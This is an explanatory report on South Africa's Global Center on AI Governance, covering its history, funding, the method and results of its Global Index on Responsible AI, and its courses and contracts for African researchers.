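# The Global Center on AI Governance as a career route for African researchers

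## What is the Global Center on AI Governance, and where did it come from?

The Global Center on AI Governance (the Center) is a South African think tank that studies how governments, especially African ones, should steer artificial intelligence. Rachel Adams, whose degrees are in literature, human rights law and philosophy, founded it with the lawyer Fola Adeleke. Its team has 13 members, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The Center has three main projects. The African Observatory on Responsible AI (the Observatory) does research, training and policy advice. The Global Index on Responsible AI (the Index) scores countries on how far they govern AI in line with human rights. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security (the Hub) is a joint venture with the University of Cape Town.

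Most of the better-known employers in this field are in or near San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford, which is a problem for anyone who cannot easily get a visa or does not want to move. The Center is one of the few places in Africa where people work on AI policy full time, and its staff have contributed to several of the continent's official AI strategies.

The Center grew out of the rights-based side of AI governance. AI governance is the laws, institutions, standards and habits through which societies decide how people build and use AI. Someone who takes a rights-based approach judges an AI policy by whether it protects people's human rights, especially those of the most vulnerable, and treats investment or growth as secondary. Responsible AI means developing, using and governing AI in ways that respect human rights and agreed ethical principles. Frontier AI safety is a separate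 field, with mostly different people, that deals with severe risks from the most capable AI systems, including catastrophic misuse and loss of human control.

### From a project to an institution

The Observatory is older than the Center. It seems to have begun at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public institute for social research. An undated HSRC project record, *African Observatory on responsible AI*, lists Adams as leading a team of three. The record's title also includes the initials of the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries and has backed the work ever since. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists an Observatory project report for 2021 to 2023, so 2021 is a reasonable estimate of when the Observatory began.

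By May 2022 the work was based at a different think tank, Research ICT Africa, which that month announced a network of African and Asian policymakers under the Observatory's name. The aid programme Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) funds the Observatory, and AI4D's project page, *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, still lists Research ICT Africa as the organisation and Adams as principal investigator. The Index also started at Research ICT Africa. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI*, the Canadian foreign ministry and IDRC launched it in December 2022, with Research ICT Africa in charge, Adams as lead and a plan to cover 120 countries.

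Sources disagree on when the Center began. A speaker biography, Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Rachel Adams*, dates its founding to 2023, while Adams and Adeleke wrote in their first annual report that they set out to build it in early 2024. Both can be right, since the biography doesn't specify what happened in 2023, which might have been a legal registration or only a decision to leave. Research ICT Africa was still publishing news of the Observatory as its own in November 2023, so the projects probably moved around the turn of the year. The Center introduced itself publicly on its website on 13 May 2024 and published the first edition of the Index in June. The gap between the founding dates means little, except that the staff of this seemingly very young organisation had already been doing the same work together for some years.

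The Observatory continued after the Center began, entering a second phase that Adams and Adeleke lead jointly, according to AI4D's *Rachel Adams*. The Center now describes the Observatory as one of its flagship projects. It also writes that it "established" the Observatory, which is true only if its founders' earlier jobs count as part of its own history. In 2025 the Observatory's work included questions in a national survey of 3,095 South Africans and an online repository of African uses of AI. Research ICT Africa remains a separate think tank with its own AI policy work, part of which it was already publishing under the label "Just AI" in 2022. For a researcher looking for openings in South Africa, Research ICT Africa and the Center are different employers.

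### The argument behind the Center

Adams set out the reasoning in the 2024 book *The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality* (Polity Press). Adams argues that AI, as companies now build it, repeats a colonial pattern in which poorer countries supply minerals, data and cheap labour, while a few firms and a few rich states keep the profits and make the decisions. In this view, AI can widen the gap between countries even when every system works as intended, because the problem is who owns the systems and who sets the terms for them.

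The Center's stated mission, to reduce the global inequalities that AI makes worse, expresses the same idea. In her 2025/26 message, Adams concluded that people who understand weak public infrastructure, exclusion from markets and uneven access to legal remedies have to take part in shaping AI, and that most decisions are currently made far away from them. In the survey, around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to, which gives her point some support, since people can hardly bargain over something they barely understand.

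But the comparison with empire covers two complaints that call for different remedies. If the problem is extraction, African governments should restrain the companies that take data and labour. If the problem is exclusion, because African firms, clinics and schools get too little of the technology, governments should want the same companies to come in soon, on terms the companies will accept. A policy that serves one aim can easily hurt the other. Perhaps a good enough law could do both, but someone would have to show that country by country, and knowing who has gained from AI so far is not enough to show it.

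### Work on national and African Union policy

The Center's staff have often served on committees that draft AI strategies. According to the Center's 2024 report, Adams was co-lead drafter of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, released in August 2024. That same month, Nigeria released a national strategy that Adeleke had helped write as a member of a committee set up by the communications minister. In South Africa, Adams, Adeleke and their colleague Mark Gaffley joined a working group at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body, that was to lead the drafting of a national strategy. Adeleke chaired its workstream on trust and regulation.

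UNESCO also gave the Observatory's team the job of leading its AI readiness assessments in Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe. These compare a country's laws, institutions and skills with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The team works through the assessment questions with ministries and local experts, looks for gaps, and makes recommendations. It had finished four of the nine assessments by the time of the 2024 report.

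The Center also points to citations in nine UNESCO readiness reports as a sign of the Index's influence. Those reports cover the same nine countries, and the Center's own team led the work on them, so the citations are weak evidence of what outsiders think of the Index. Colombia's use of the data in its draft AI policy is better evidence.

South Africa's draft national AI policy shows that a seat on a committee can guarantee little. The cabinet approved the draft for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later, News24 found that several of the academic journals in its references did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem and withdrew the draft on 26 April, conceding that the failure had damaged its credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In June, SAnews' *Cabinet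 approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported that the cabinet had approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the text. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal notice to 12 June.

Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new draft of the country's AI policy should reach the cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised, with public comment only after that. In late November, the officials redrafting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief members on it, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, and members are now considering a separate AI act.

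There is no evidence that anyone at the Center was involved in the false references. The working group was based in a research council, while the withdrawn text came from the communications minister, and it is unclear how much of the group's work went into that text. Despite the Center's three seats on the working group, South Africa still has no AI policy in force. The Center says it will keep working closely with the government on the national strategy, and it plans a series of events with Google on what the national policy should prioritise.

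### Who runs it

Two people lead the Center, and both have other jobs. Adams is chief executive. Since January 2026 she has also been research professor and executive director at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute where she previously held a more junior post. Adeleke is executive director of the Center and leads the Observatory. He became an assistant professor at Saint Mary's University in Canada in August 2025. He wrote the outlook for the coming year in the latest annual report, which may suggest that he handles more of the daily running, but the Center doesn't say how the two divide the work.

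A chief executive who also runs a well-known Cambridge institute can help junior researchers find opportunities that few African think tanks can offer, but she has less time for a small team in another hemisphere.

The Center has limited formal oversight. Two of the three members of its board of directors, Adams and Adeleke, are the executives the board supervises. The third is Crain Soudien, an emeritus professor at the University of Cape Town who works on the sociology of education. In 2025/26 the Center added an international advisory board, whose members include Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation, and Ololade Shyllon, a director of privacy and data policy at Meta.

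### Who pays

All three main projects depend on funding from the AI4D programme. Its first phase began in 2020 with money from IDRC and SIDA, the Swedish aid agency. The second runs from April 2024 to March 2029 as a partnership between IDRC and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). FCDO's annual review of the programme, *AI for Development* (2025), puts the budget at £63.6 million, of which £53 million is British. The Center gets only a fraction of this because the budget covers the whole programme, which in its first year took on 34 projects and supported university laboratories in 11 African countries.

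Five years is long for a research grant, which let the Center plan a second edition of the Index while finishing the first. The programme's weak point is its British funding, because Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. In *UK aid spending to 2029*, the official aid watchdog, ICAI, puts the fall at 42% between 2023 and 2027-28, with a drop of 24% in the 2026-27 financial year alone.

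No announcement suggests that the cuts have reached AI4D, but the published figures do not rule it out. FCDO's project tracker, *AI for Development*, lists the programme as at the implementation stage. In March 2026 ministers set three-year aid budgets in FCDO's *Official Development Assistance Programme Allocations 2026 to 2029* (2026), but kept the right to revise them. The accompanying *Impact assessment* says that FCDO will "rationalise" the programmes it manages centrally, which should worry any grantee. AI4D appears to be one of these programmes, since it spans two continents and belongs to no country office.

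Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one line for digital work in the new allocations, £70 million over three years for a directorate called Global Tech. He could not establish whether that line funds AI4D. By April 2025, Britain had paid out about £6.5 million of its £53 million for AI4D. Spread evenly, the remaining £46.5 million comes to a little under £12 million a year, or about half of Global Tech's annual budget. If the money does come from Global Tech, the directorate can afford it on paper, but AI4D would be an obvious place to look for savings. AI4D's donor group has already lost the American aid agency USAID, which dropped out when Washington restructured it. For anyone planning around the Center, it is safest to assume that the money now in sight ends in March 2029 and may be less than promised.

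The grant also gives the Index's funders a reason to want African scores to rise. The FCDO measures AI4D's success on policy by the number of African and Asian countries that improve their score on the Index. The donors pay the Center to score countries, and they pay the Center and others to help some of those countries write better policies. In April 2025, before data collection for the second edition had started, the FCDO already expected scores to rise in countries where AI4D is active. None of this shows that anybody manipulates the results.

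Technology companies have also funded the Center's work. In 2024, Meta commissioned a study of AI across Africa and three policy briefs. Its public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye, the region Shyllon covers for the company, later commissioned a report on how governments there could bring their AI rules closer together. Google commissioned model frameworks for regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let firms test products under a regulator's supervision) and for data protection across borders, and a training toolkit for African data protection authorities. It also partnered with the Center on a fully funded first run of a course on the economics of AI. The Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and the South African government have also provided money.

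The Google toolkit is the commission that most deserves scrutiny, because data protection authorities would be the ones to investigate Google. Two of Meta's three briefs dealt with the benefits or implications of open-source AI, when Meta was the best-known American company giving its models away. The Center has also become less clear about how it labels the two companies. It listed Meta among its funders in its first annual report, but listed both companies only as partners in the second, though it described the commissions openly elsewhere in that report.

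However, the Center also publishes work that its corporate clients would not have ordered. Samuel Segun, one of its senior researchers, wrote *The Global Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models* in February 2025, around the time the Center was presenting its work for Meta. Luminate paid for a report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that places the industry in a long history of extraction. GIZ is paying for a study of whether African countries could pass AI laws they can enforce, with Kenya as the test case. The Center seems to write what it likes overall, but a reader should check who paid for any particular report before relying on it.

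## How does the Global Index on Responsible AI work, and what has it found?

The Index scores each country from 0 to 100, and the Center has published two editions, in June 2024 and July 2026. For each edition, a local expert in every country, called a country researcher, looked for laws, strategies, programmes and studies, then answered a long questionnaire about them and attached the evidence. Reviewers checked the answers, and the Center turned them into scores.

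### The first edition

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) covered 138 countries, including 41 in Africa, using evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. It divided responsible AI into 19 thematic areas, such as gender equality, impact assessments and public procurement, grouped into three dimensions: human rights, governance and capacities.

In every area, country researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, which the Index calls pillars. Government frameworks are laws, policies, strategies and guidelines. Government actions are steps a government takes to carry out a framework, or initiatives it runs without one. The last pillar, non-state actors, covers the work of universities, civil society groups and companies. The questionnaire had 98 questions for each area, or 1,862 in all.

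Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy (2025), in *Strengthening AI governance*, used the Index's data and described how the scoring works. A country gets a score from 0 to 100 for each pillar in each area, which makes 57 scores. The 19 scores in a pillar give an average, and the overall score combines the three averages:

Overall score = 0.4 × (frameworks × c₁) + 0.4 × (actions × c₂) + 0.2 × (non-state actors × c₃)

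The three coefficients (c₁, c₂ and c₃) adjust for how well the country is governed overall. The Center built them from World Bank ratings of the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption, and from ratings of free expression and association by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. Each coefficient has a minimum of 0.25, so every country keeps at least a quarter of its original score.

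The coefficients can affect a country's score more than its AI policies do. Suppose two countries have identical AI laws, programmes and research, worth 40 points each before the adjustment. If the highest coefficient is 1, the country with the best general ratings keeps its 40 points and the country with the worst ends up with 10. Part of the gap between Europe and Africa in 2024 therefore came from the general ratings rather than AI policy, though it's reasonable to think that a law is worth less where courts are weak.

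The Netherlands came first with 86.16, and Germany scored 82.77. Two-thirds of countries scored 25 or less. Georgia, in the middle of the table at 60th, scored 17.83, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024). Africa's average was 5.83, the lowest of any region, compared with 38.94 for Europe. Adams and colleagues found national AI strategies in 39% of countries, but most were unenforceable. Only 35 countries had a framework that offered any remedy to people harmed by AI.

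### From a Kenyan study to a score

The evidence behind Kenya's 2024 score included a study on gender equality by a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The centre examined the default gender of AI assistants and what it might mean for African women, and warned that Kenya could import gender bias along with foreign technology. Adams and colleagues highlighted the study as an example of universities' work on women's rights in AI, so it belongs to the non-state actors pillar of the gender equality area.

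Even a perfect 100 for gender equality in that pillar would have added only about 1.05 points at most to Kenya's total. Gender equality is one of 19 areas, so 100 points there add about 5.3 to the pillar's average, and the pillar makes up 20% of the total. The coefficient can only lower the gain, to about a quarter of a point at the minimum. A perfect score for a government framework on gender would have added up to 2.1 points.

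A government that wants to climb the ranking therefore has to cover many areas, and the easiest way is to publish a broad national strategy that mentions most of them.

### The second edition

The Center planned to publish the Index every year, with a second edition in early 2025. Country researchers began collecting evidence only in September 2025, and the Center published the results in July 2026. By then it had redesigned much of the Index.

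| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Countries | 138 (41 in Africa) | 135 (39 in Africa) |
| Period of evidence | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Dimensions | Human rights; governance; capacities | Trust and safety; labour and skills; inclusion and diversity; ethics and sustainability; AI in public services |
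| Pillars | Government frameworks; government actions; non-state actors | AI policy, including its implementation; civil society engagement; enabling conditions |
| Highest score | Netherlands, 86.16 | Norway, 74.66 |
| African average | 5.83 | 22 |

The most useful change is a sharper distinction between having a framework and implementing it. Country researchers now look for signs that a government has acted on its commitments, such as a budget, an oversight body, a monitoring system or a public consultation. The Global Center on AI Governance's press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives no weights for the new pillars and refers readers to the Index's website for the methodology, so it is unclear from the release whether the 2024 formula still applies. The pillar on enabling conditions may partly replace the earlier coefficients.

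The world average is about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27. Africa again has the lowest average of any region, at 22. Nigeria has the highest score in Africa, 45.93, and ranks 38th in the world. Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco also score above the world average, but South Africa, where the Center is based, does not.

Across the 39 African countries, the researchers recorded 170 cases in which a framework covered one of the Index's policy areas. Only 21% of these, or about 36, are legally enforceable, an average of less than one per country. Most of the others come from non-binding frameworks, such as strategies and guidance, or from drafts.

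Implementation is patchy too. Worldwide, the researchers found evidence of it in 55% of the cases where a framework is active, and in 45% of those in the Global South. In Africa the rate is 65.52% for labour and skills but only 20.45% for ethics and sustainability. These percentages match 19 cases out of 29 and 9 out of 44, so a few new programmes could change either figure a lot. Labour and skills may do well because training courses are easy to start. Worldwide, 72 countries have frameworks on retraining workers, but only 39 have frameworks that protect them.

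About 58% of countries have an AI transparency framework, but only 18% require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. The researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

The Center gives two figures for the evidence behind the Index. In the press release, it credits the 135 country researchers with more than 68,000 data points. In its latest annual report, it says it "collected and analysed" more than 100,000, with a network of over 150 people who gathered and validated evidence. The Center doesn't define "data point" in either document.

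The 68,000 are probably the country researchers' own answers, about 500 per country. The 100,000 may also include reviewers' entries or figures from other organisations, or it may be a total from before the Center cleaned the data, since the annual report came out first. Both are well below the roughly 257,000 answers the first edition would have produced if every researcher had answered every question, so the second questionnaire was probably much shorter.

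### Comparing the two editions

The new scores are not comparable with those from 2024. Africa's average has nearly quadrupled since then, while the Netherlands has dropped from 86.16 to 69.58 and the United States from 72.8 to 53.34. The new method is a far more plausible explanation than Dutch AI governance getting a fifth worse in two years while Africa's improved that much.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025) for web developers promised "time-series comparisons" in the second edition. The Center's press release compares the number of topics that countries' frameworks cover, which is a sounder basis for comparison than the scores. The average rose from 2.5 topics to 4.7 (88%) in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 (35%) in the Global North. The gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4, even though the percentages make it look as if the South is catching up.

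Rankings are only slightly safer to compare than scores, because new indicators can reorder countries even if nothing in those countries has changed. Nigeria's government nonetheless celebrated a rise of 42 places, which its minister, Bosun Tijani, attributed to the country's deliberate efforts to build a responsible AI sector (allAfrica, 2026).

Nigeria may well have improved, since it released its national strategy during the period the second edition covers. But Adeleke had helped to write that strategy, so the Center was partly judging the work of one of its own leaders. A separate country researcher collected the evidence, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The Center should explain how it handles such cases, especially since it advises several of the governments it scores.

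### Does the Index reward paperwork?

Adams and colleagues wrote that the Index's first edition did not measure the quality or performance of the frameworks it counted, or whether the AI systems in use met responsible AI standards. Puerta Pereira (2025) compared nine AI indexes in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* and listed this as the Index's main limitation, along with its dependence on what countries report about themselves. Kumar and colleagues wrote that a government that publishes a lot may outscore one that does more but publishes less.

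International cooperation, the highest-scoring area in 2024, illustrates this. Most countries scored well there by citing their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 UNESCO member states had adopted.

The Center has tried to deal with the problem twice. In 2024 it used government actions and the coefficients as stand-ins for quality. The coefficients were a poor measure, because the general strength of a country's courts is a weak guide to whether a particular AI policy works. The 2026 data on implementation is much better. The Center found no evidence of implementation for almost half of the active frameworks, which a simple count of documents would have missed. But a committee set up by a government still counts as evidence even if it never does anything useful.

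The 2026 results make more sense as a measure of how much of a rights-based agenda each country has adopted than as a general measure of competence, which would make some of them look odd. Nigeria, for example, scores slightly higher than New Zealand (45.81) and Singapore (45.21), and Kyrgyzstan is second in Asia, ahead of South Korea. Whitehead (2026) made a similar point in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, that governing AI well on this measure is not the same as deploying it.

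People in countries with high scores can still be exposed to harmful AI. Kenya and Ghana rank third and fourth in Africa, but the researchers documented uses of AI in both countries that pose an unacceptable risk.

### One researcher per country

In both editions, most of the Center's information about each country came from a single country researcher. In 2024, regional partner organisations recruited and trained these researchers. A team leader, outside reviewers and the Center's core team then checked their answers, according to Kumar and colleagues. For the second edition, the Center recruited researchers, coordinators and reviewers through an open call and "streamlined" the review, but it doesn't say what it cut.

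Reviewers can catch a false or exaggerated entry fairly easily because the researcher has to attach evidence, but omissions are much harder to notice. If a researcher overlooks a ministry's guideline, a reviewer abroad may never learn that it exists, and the country scores as if it had no guideline. These omissions lower scores, probably most in countries where governments put little online. Africa's low average may therefore overstate how far behind the continent is.

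Researchers also have little time. *Invitation to Collaborate*, Adeleke's message to possible partners in Europe and North America, estimated 40 to 60 hours for data collection and review. If that covers one country, with about 500 data points, a researcher can spend five to seven minutes on each. Many answers will take seconds, especially where a country has no policy, but the estimate still leaves little time to search for obscure documents or interview officials.

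The Center could test reliability by having two people score the same country separately and publishing how often they agree. The 2024 report has no such figure. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* counts 97 researchers across 54 countries, or nearly two per country, for a different ranking, the Africa AI Governance Index. Extra researchers only help test reliability if they work independently.

### The trouble with a single number

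Critics of composite indices object that the ranking depends on choices nobody can prove right. For example, government frameworks count for exactly twice as much as the work of universities, companies and civil society, with no obvious reason for that ratio. Kumar and colleagues describe the 2024 weights as theoretical assumptions that may leave out relevant parts of AI governance.

Averaging also lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. In 2024 Japan scored low on frameworks and high on actions, Slovenia did the opposite, and their totals were similar. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign that there are many routes to responsible AI. That may be true for a government choosing what to do next, but a training programme can't replace the law a person needs when an algorithm wrongly denies them a benefit.

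Publishers of other indices test how much their choices of method affect the rankings. WIPO (2025), the UN agency for intellectual property, publishes the Global Innovation Index with an audit in which analysts recalculate the ranking many times with different weights, formulas and estimates for missing data. Every published 2025 rank fell within the range that 90% of these simulations produced. The 2024 report on responsible AI contains no such test. Without one, it is best to treat countries a point or two apart, such as Nigeria, New Zealand and Singapore, as tied.

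The Center has been fairly open about these limits. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that any index is subject to cultural and political biases. They also printed a foreword in which the Paris Peace Forum, which had given the project an award in 2022, compared all such methods to a "sausage factory" but judged this one solid. More usefully, the Center made the first edition's country-level data free to download and promised to do the same for the second. Anyone can rerun the ranking with different weights, which would make a good first paper for a researcher entering the field.

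### Who uses it

Adeleke writes that the first edition of the Index informed the national AI strategies of Kenya and Colombia, and EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* repeats the claim. EWMI is a partner in the project, so this is not independent confirmation. "Informed" could mean anything from a brief mention to extensive use. Colombia's draft policy uses the Index's data, but the claim about Kenya relies on statements by people who work on the Index.

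The Center also counted more than 30 publications from over 20 countries that cited the Index in 2025/26. They include work by the OECD, the UN's development agency and the governments of Australia and New Zealand. The Index has become a standard reference, though these citations do not show that it has changed policy.

If governments start to write their strategies around the Index, it will become harder to interpret, because a ministry that adds a paragraph on each listed topic will raise its score, whatever happens afterwards. For research on a particular country, the documents that the country researcher collected are more useful than the rank. They also need updating, because the evidence stops in September 2025, too early to include South Africa's withdrawn draft policy, for example.

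## What training and paid work does the Center offer African researchers?

The Center offers four courses, a few places to publish, short contracts on the Index and staff jobs. Anyone can take the free course, but the Center has only 13 staff and rarely advertises a vacancy.

### The courses

| Course | Length | Places | Cost | Entry requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Responsible AI | Self-paced | Over 1,000 in the first intake | Free | Open registration |
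| AI, Ethics and Policy in Africa (University of Cape Town) | Five weeks, two sessions a week | 30 in 2025 | R5,000 in 2025 | Bachelor's degree |
| AI and Human Rights in Africa (University of Pretoria) | Five days | 25 in 2026 | $150 in 2026 | CV, motivation letter and one reference |
| The Economics of AI in Africa (University of the Witwatersrand) | Five to six weeks, two lectures a week | 25 in the first run | Free in the first run, then R17,250 | Bachelor's degree; the first run also asked for professional experience |

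The free course covers AI law, ethical debates, global inequality, harms to women and African policy responses. Selamwit Engida Abdella, a researcher at the Center, developed and narrates it. The Center planned for 200 people but admitted more than 1,000, according to its *GCG Annual Report* (2026). With no fee or timetable, the course is a good way to find out whether the subject is interesting enough to spend money on.

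The Cape Town course started in 2024 as a 12-week pilot with 20 people. The next year the Center and the university's EthicsLab cut it to five weeks and ran it twice. Both runs had more applicants than places. The topics in the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Ethics & Policy in Africa* (2025) include bias, African ethical frameworks, privacy, regional integration and autonomous systems. The fee was about $270 at the time. Participants earn a certificate of attendance, which doesn't show employers how well they did.

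The Pretoria course is the cheapest of the three university courses. In its first year it had 17 seminars and 50 participants from 20 African countries, including policymakers, data protection commissioners, academics and company managers. For a junior researcher, meeting the other participants may have been more useful than the seminars, because it is hard to spend a week with a data protection commissioner otherwise. *AI and Human Rights in Africa*, from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, advertised a smaller version for 12 to 16 October 2026, with 25 places and 15 sessions, all on Zoom. The sessions covered topics ranging from social protection and disability to national security and remedies for people harmed by AI. To get the certificate, participants had to attend every session and write reflection notes each day.

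The course at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) is the newest and by far the most expensive. The first run, in March and April 2026, was free to all 25 participants through the partnership with Google. Opportunities for Africans, a website that lists scholarships, described it as a course for public officials, development agencies, companies and academics, and applicants needed work experience that would add to the discussion. The September intake costs R17,250, or roughly $1,000, according to Wits Plus' *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence in Africa (Sep Intake)*. That is $85 to $100 a lecture, compared with about $27 in Cape Town and $10 in Pretoria.

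The Wits course has the most demanding assessment. Half the mark comes from reflection notes and half from a policy hackathon, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. Adams and Adeleke teach three of the ten topics, and outside academics teach the rest, including competition law, trade and intellectual property. The course is a reasonable choice for an economist or competition lawyer whose employer will pay, but someone paying their own way would do better to start with Pretoria.

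Scholarships are scarce. In 2025 the Center gave five African women scholarships of R5,000 each for the Cape Town course. The total, R25,000, was less than the price of two places on the second Wits course. The recipients included an engineering graduate from Sudan, a Kenyan lawyer working on the governance of AI agents and a development specialist from The Gambia. The Center also paid for ten women to attend a conference on gender and AI in Nairobi that August. Pretoria also has a limited number of scholarships and warns that competition is strong.

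### A first publication

The Center launched an online magazine, *The Algorithmic Review*, in November 2025, with Segun as editor. Outsiders can pitch articles. The magazine is meant to explain research to the public, but the Center also describes its articles as peer-reviewed. This combination is unusual, and a hiring committee may not treat an article there as equal to a journal paper.

The Global Center on AI Governance's magazine, *The Algorithmic Review*, is small. It lists eight items, including an introduction to the magazine itself and another to *Ideas from the Palaver Tree*, a collection of essays by people who took the Center's courses, edited by Abdella and Adeleke. The collection is probably the easiest place for someone who has just finished a course to get a first byline. Outsiders have less room elsewhere on the Center's website, where staff wrote or co-wrote at least 13 of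 the 16 analysis pieces and policy briefs listed for the year to February 2026.

An academic would get more from a paper in *Data & Policy*, an open-access journal from Cambridge University Press. In 2024 the Observatory led a track on AI ethics and policy in Africa at the journal's conference in London, and nine papers from the partnership came out in a special collection that December. That was a single opportunity, but the Center's news page has carried similar ones. In January 2025 it posted a call for papers for an Oxford series on AI in society, and that December it posted a call, now closed, for policy papers on small African AI firms. The calls are irregular, so it helps to check the page often.

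### Working as a country researcher

For most African researchers, the best chance of paid work with the Center is collecting evidence on one country for the Index. Applicants to the July 2025 call had to know their country's recent AI policy, speak English and an official language of the country, and be able to approach officials for evidence. They also needed a stable internet connection and could not have a conflict of interest, which probably excludes anyone drafting the government's AI policy.

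Successful applicants trained in September and collected evidence from October to December. The training covered the Index's method and its approach to human rights, with sessions on gender equality, children's rights and disability. The Center and regional organisations supervised the researchers, who received a handbook with definitions and examples for each topic.

The country researcher job has shrunk since the first edition. In 2023 BIRN, a network of investigative journalists recruiting country researchers in the Balkans, wanted people available full time from mid-October to the following March. The 2025 call asked for 60 to 80 hours, or about two working weeks. A researcher could do that in the evenings alongside a full-time job, but could not live on the pay.

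Two versions of the 2025 call give different pay. A jobs-board listing, *Country Researcher*, gives $1,000 to $3,000 a month and labels the job entry-level. *Join the Global Index on Responsible AI as a Country Researcher* (Ogar, 2025) gives the same range as the total for each researcher, depending on how much evidence there is and the local cost of living. Ogar's version is much more likely to be right, because it explains how the Center sets the fee and $3,000 a month would be strangely high for five or six hours' work a week. Applicants should still get the figure in writing.

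On Ogar's figures, the pay is between $12.50 and $50 an hour. The 60 to 80 hours in the public call may already include training, since Adeleke's message to possible partners estimated 20 hours of training and 40 to 60 hours of work, which adds up to the same total. If training is extra, the range falls to between $10 and $37.50. Because the fee rises with the cost of living, many African researchers are probably in the lower half of the range. The lowest fee would roughly cover one place on the second Wits course.

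The Center pays African researchers for this work, but Adeleke asked organisations in Europe and North America to do it unpaid because the Center was keeping its money for poorer and underrepresented regions. He expected those organisations to assign people with a master's degree or doctorate. The public call doesn't name a degree, but it asks for "in-depth knowledge" of AI governance and advanced research skills. These requirements are higher than "entry-level" suggests, although the pay fits that description. A recent graduate who has written something solid about their own country's AI or data protection policy would have a reasonable case for being selected.

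### How many contracts are there?

More than 1,000 people applied for about 150 places in the second edition's network, a success rate of at most 15%. That figure is worldwide and includes coordinators and reviewers as well as country researchers.

The Index covered 39 African countries, with one researcher each, and has so far appeared every two years, which averages about 20 African contracts a year. The 39 contracts total 2,340 to 3,120 hours, at most about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If every African researcher received a fee in the advertised range, the Center paid them $39,000 to $117,000 in total.

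The odds also depend heavily on the country. Nigeria gets one place, the same as much smaller countries, though it surely has far more qualified applicants. The second edition left out 15 of Africa's 54 countries. The Center may have struggled to find suitable people in some of them, though it hasn't said so. If it did, a good applicant from one of those countries would have an unusually strong chance.

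If the Center keeps to the same schedule, the next call should come around the middle of 2027. The Center also offers other short contracts around each edition. For the second edition, it advertised for someone to build and run the online questionnaire for about four hours a day from August to November 2025 (*We are Hiring! Survey Solutions Admin*). That job required survey software skills but no knowledge of AI policy, and it involved several times as many hours as a country researcher's contract.

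### Staff jobs

The Center's news page lists one staff vacancy between March 2024 and March 2026, for a community manager in June 2024. The Center may advertise other jobs elsewhere or hire people it already knows, but its staff grew only slightly in 2025/26, and several of the 13 work in communications or management, so research posts rarely open.

The people who do have research jobs there get a lot of responsibility. Leah Junck, the head of research, led the national survey of South African attitudes to AI and wrote about the results with Adams for *The Conversation*, a news site where academics write for the general public. Samuel Segun, a senior researcher, edits the magazine and led several co-authors on a paper about what AI safety should mean in Africa. Mark Gaffley has joined a UN-backed roundtable on military AI and is a visiting fellow at Wits, where he works on inequality.

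Ayantola Alayande's publications give the best idea of what a less senior researcher does in a year. In the 12 months from March 2025, he co-wrote a study of technology policy and democracy in five African countries, a training manual for South Africa's information regulator and an article on whether African governments were writing AI strategies too early. He also wrote a two-part essay on industrial policy. That is a lot to publish in a year, and it would help in almost any later application. The work also covers a very wide range of topics. Much of the Center's research follows what funders commission, so a researcher who wants to become the leading expert on one problem may find it hard to keep working on that problem for long.

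All four, along with Abdella, have honorary teaching posts at the University of Cape Town, which came out of their work on the ethics course. Such posts are rarely paid, but a university affiliation helps with grant applications and academic jobs. Junck, Segun and Gaffley have doctorates and are honorary senior lecturers. Alayande and Abdella, whom the Center lists without the title "Dr", are honorary lecturers. The Center seems to hire some researchers without doctorates, though this is based on only two people.

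### What the work teaches

Country researchers learn to find government policy documents on obscure websites, to tell a binding law from a statement of intent, and to defend each judgement to a reviewer. These skills are useful for jobs in ministries, regulators, human rights organisations and UN agencies. The contract also gives researchers a reason to contact officials who might otherwise ignore them.

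But country researchers follow a set questionnaire, so they get little practice in choosing a research question or designing a study. They also don't test AI models, write code, build statistical models or estimate how likely an accident is. The courses mainly teach law, ethics and policy, with some economics at Wits. Someone who wants to do technical governance, such as working out how an auditor could check a company's safety tests, will have to learn most of it elsewhere.

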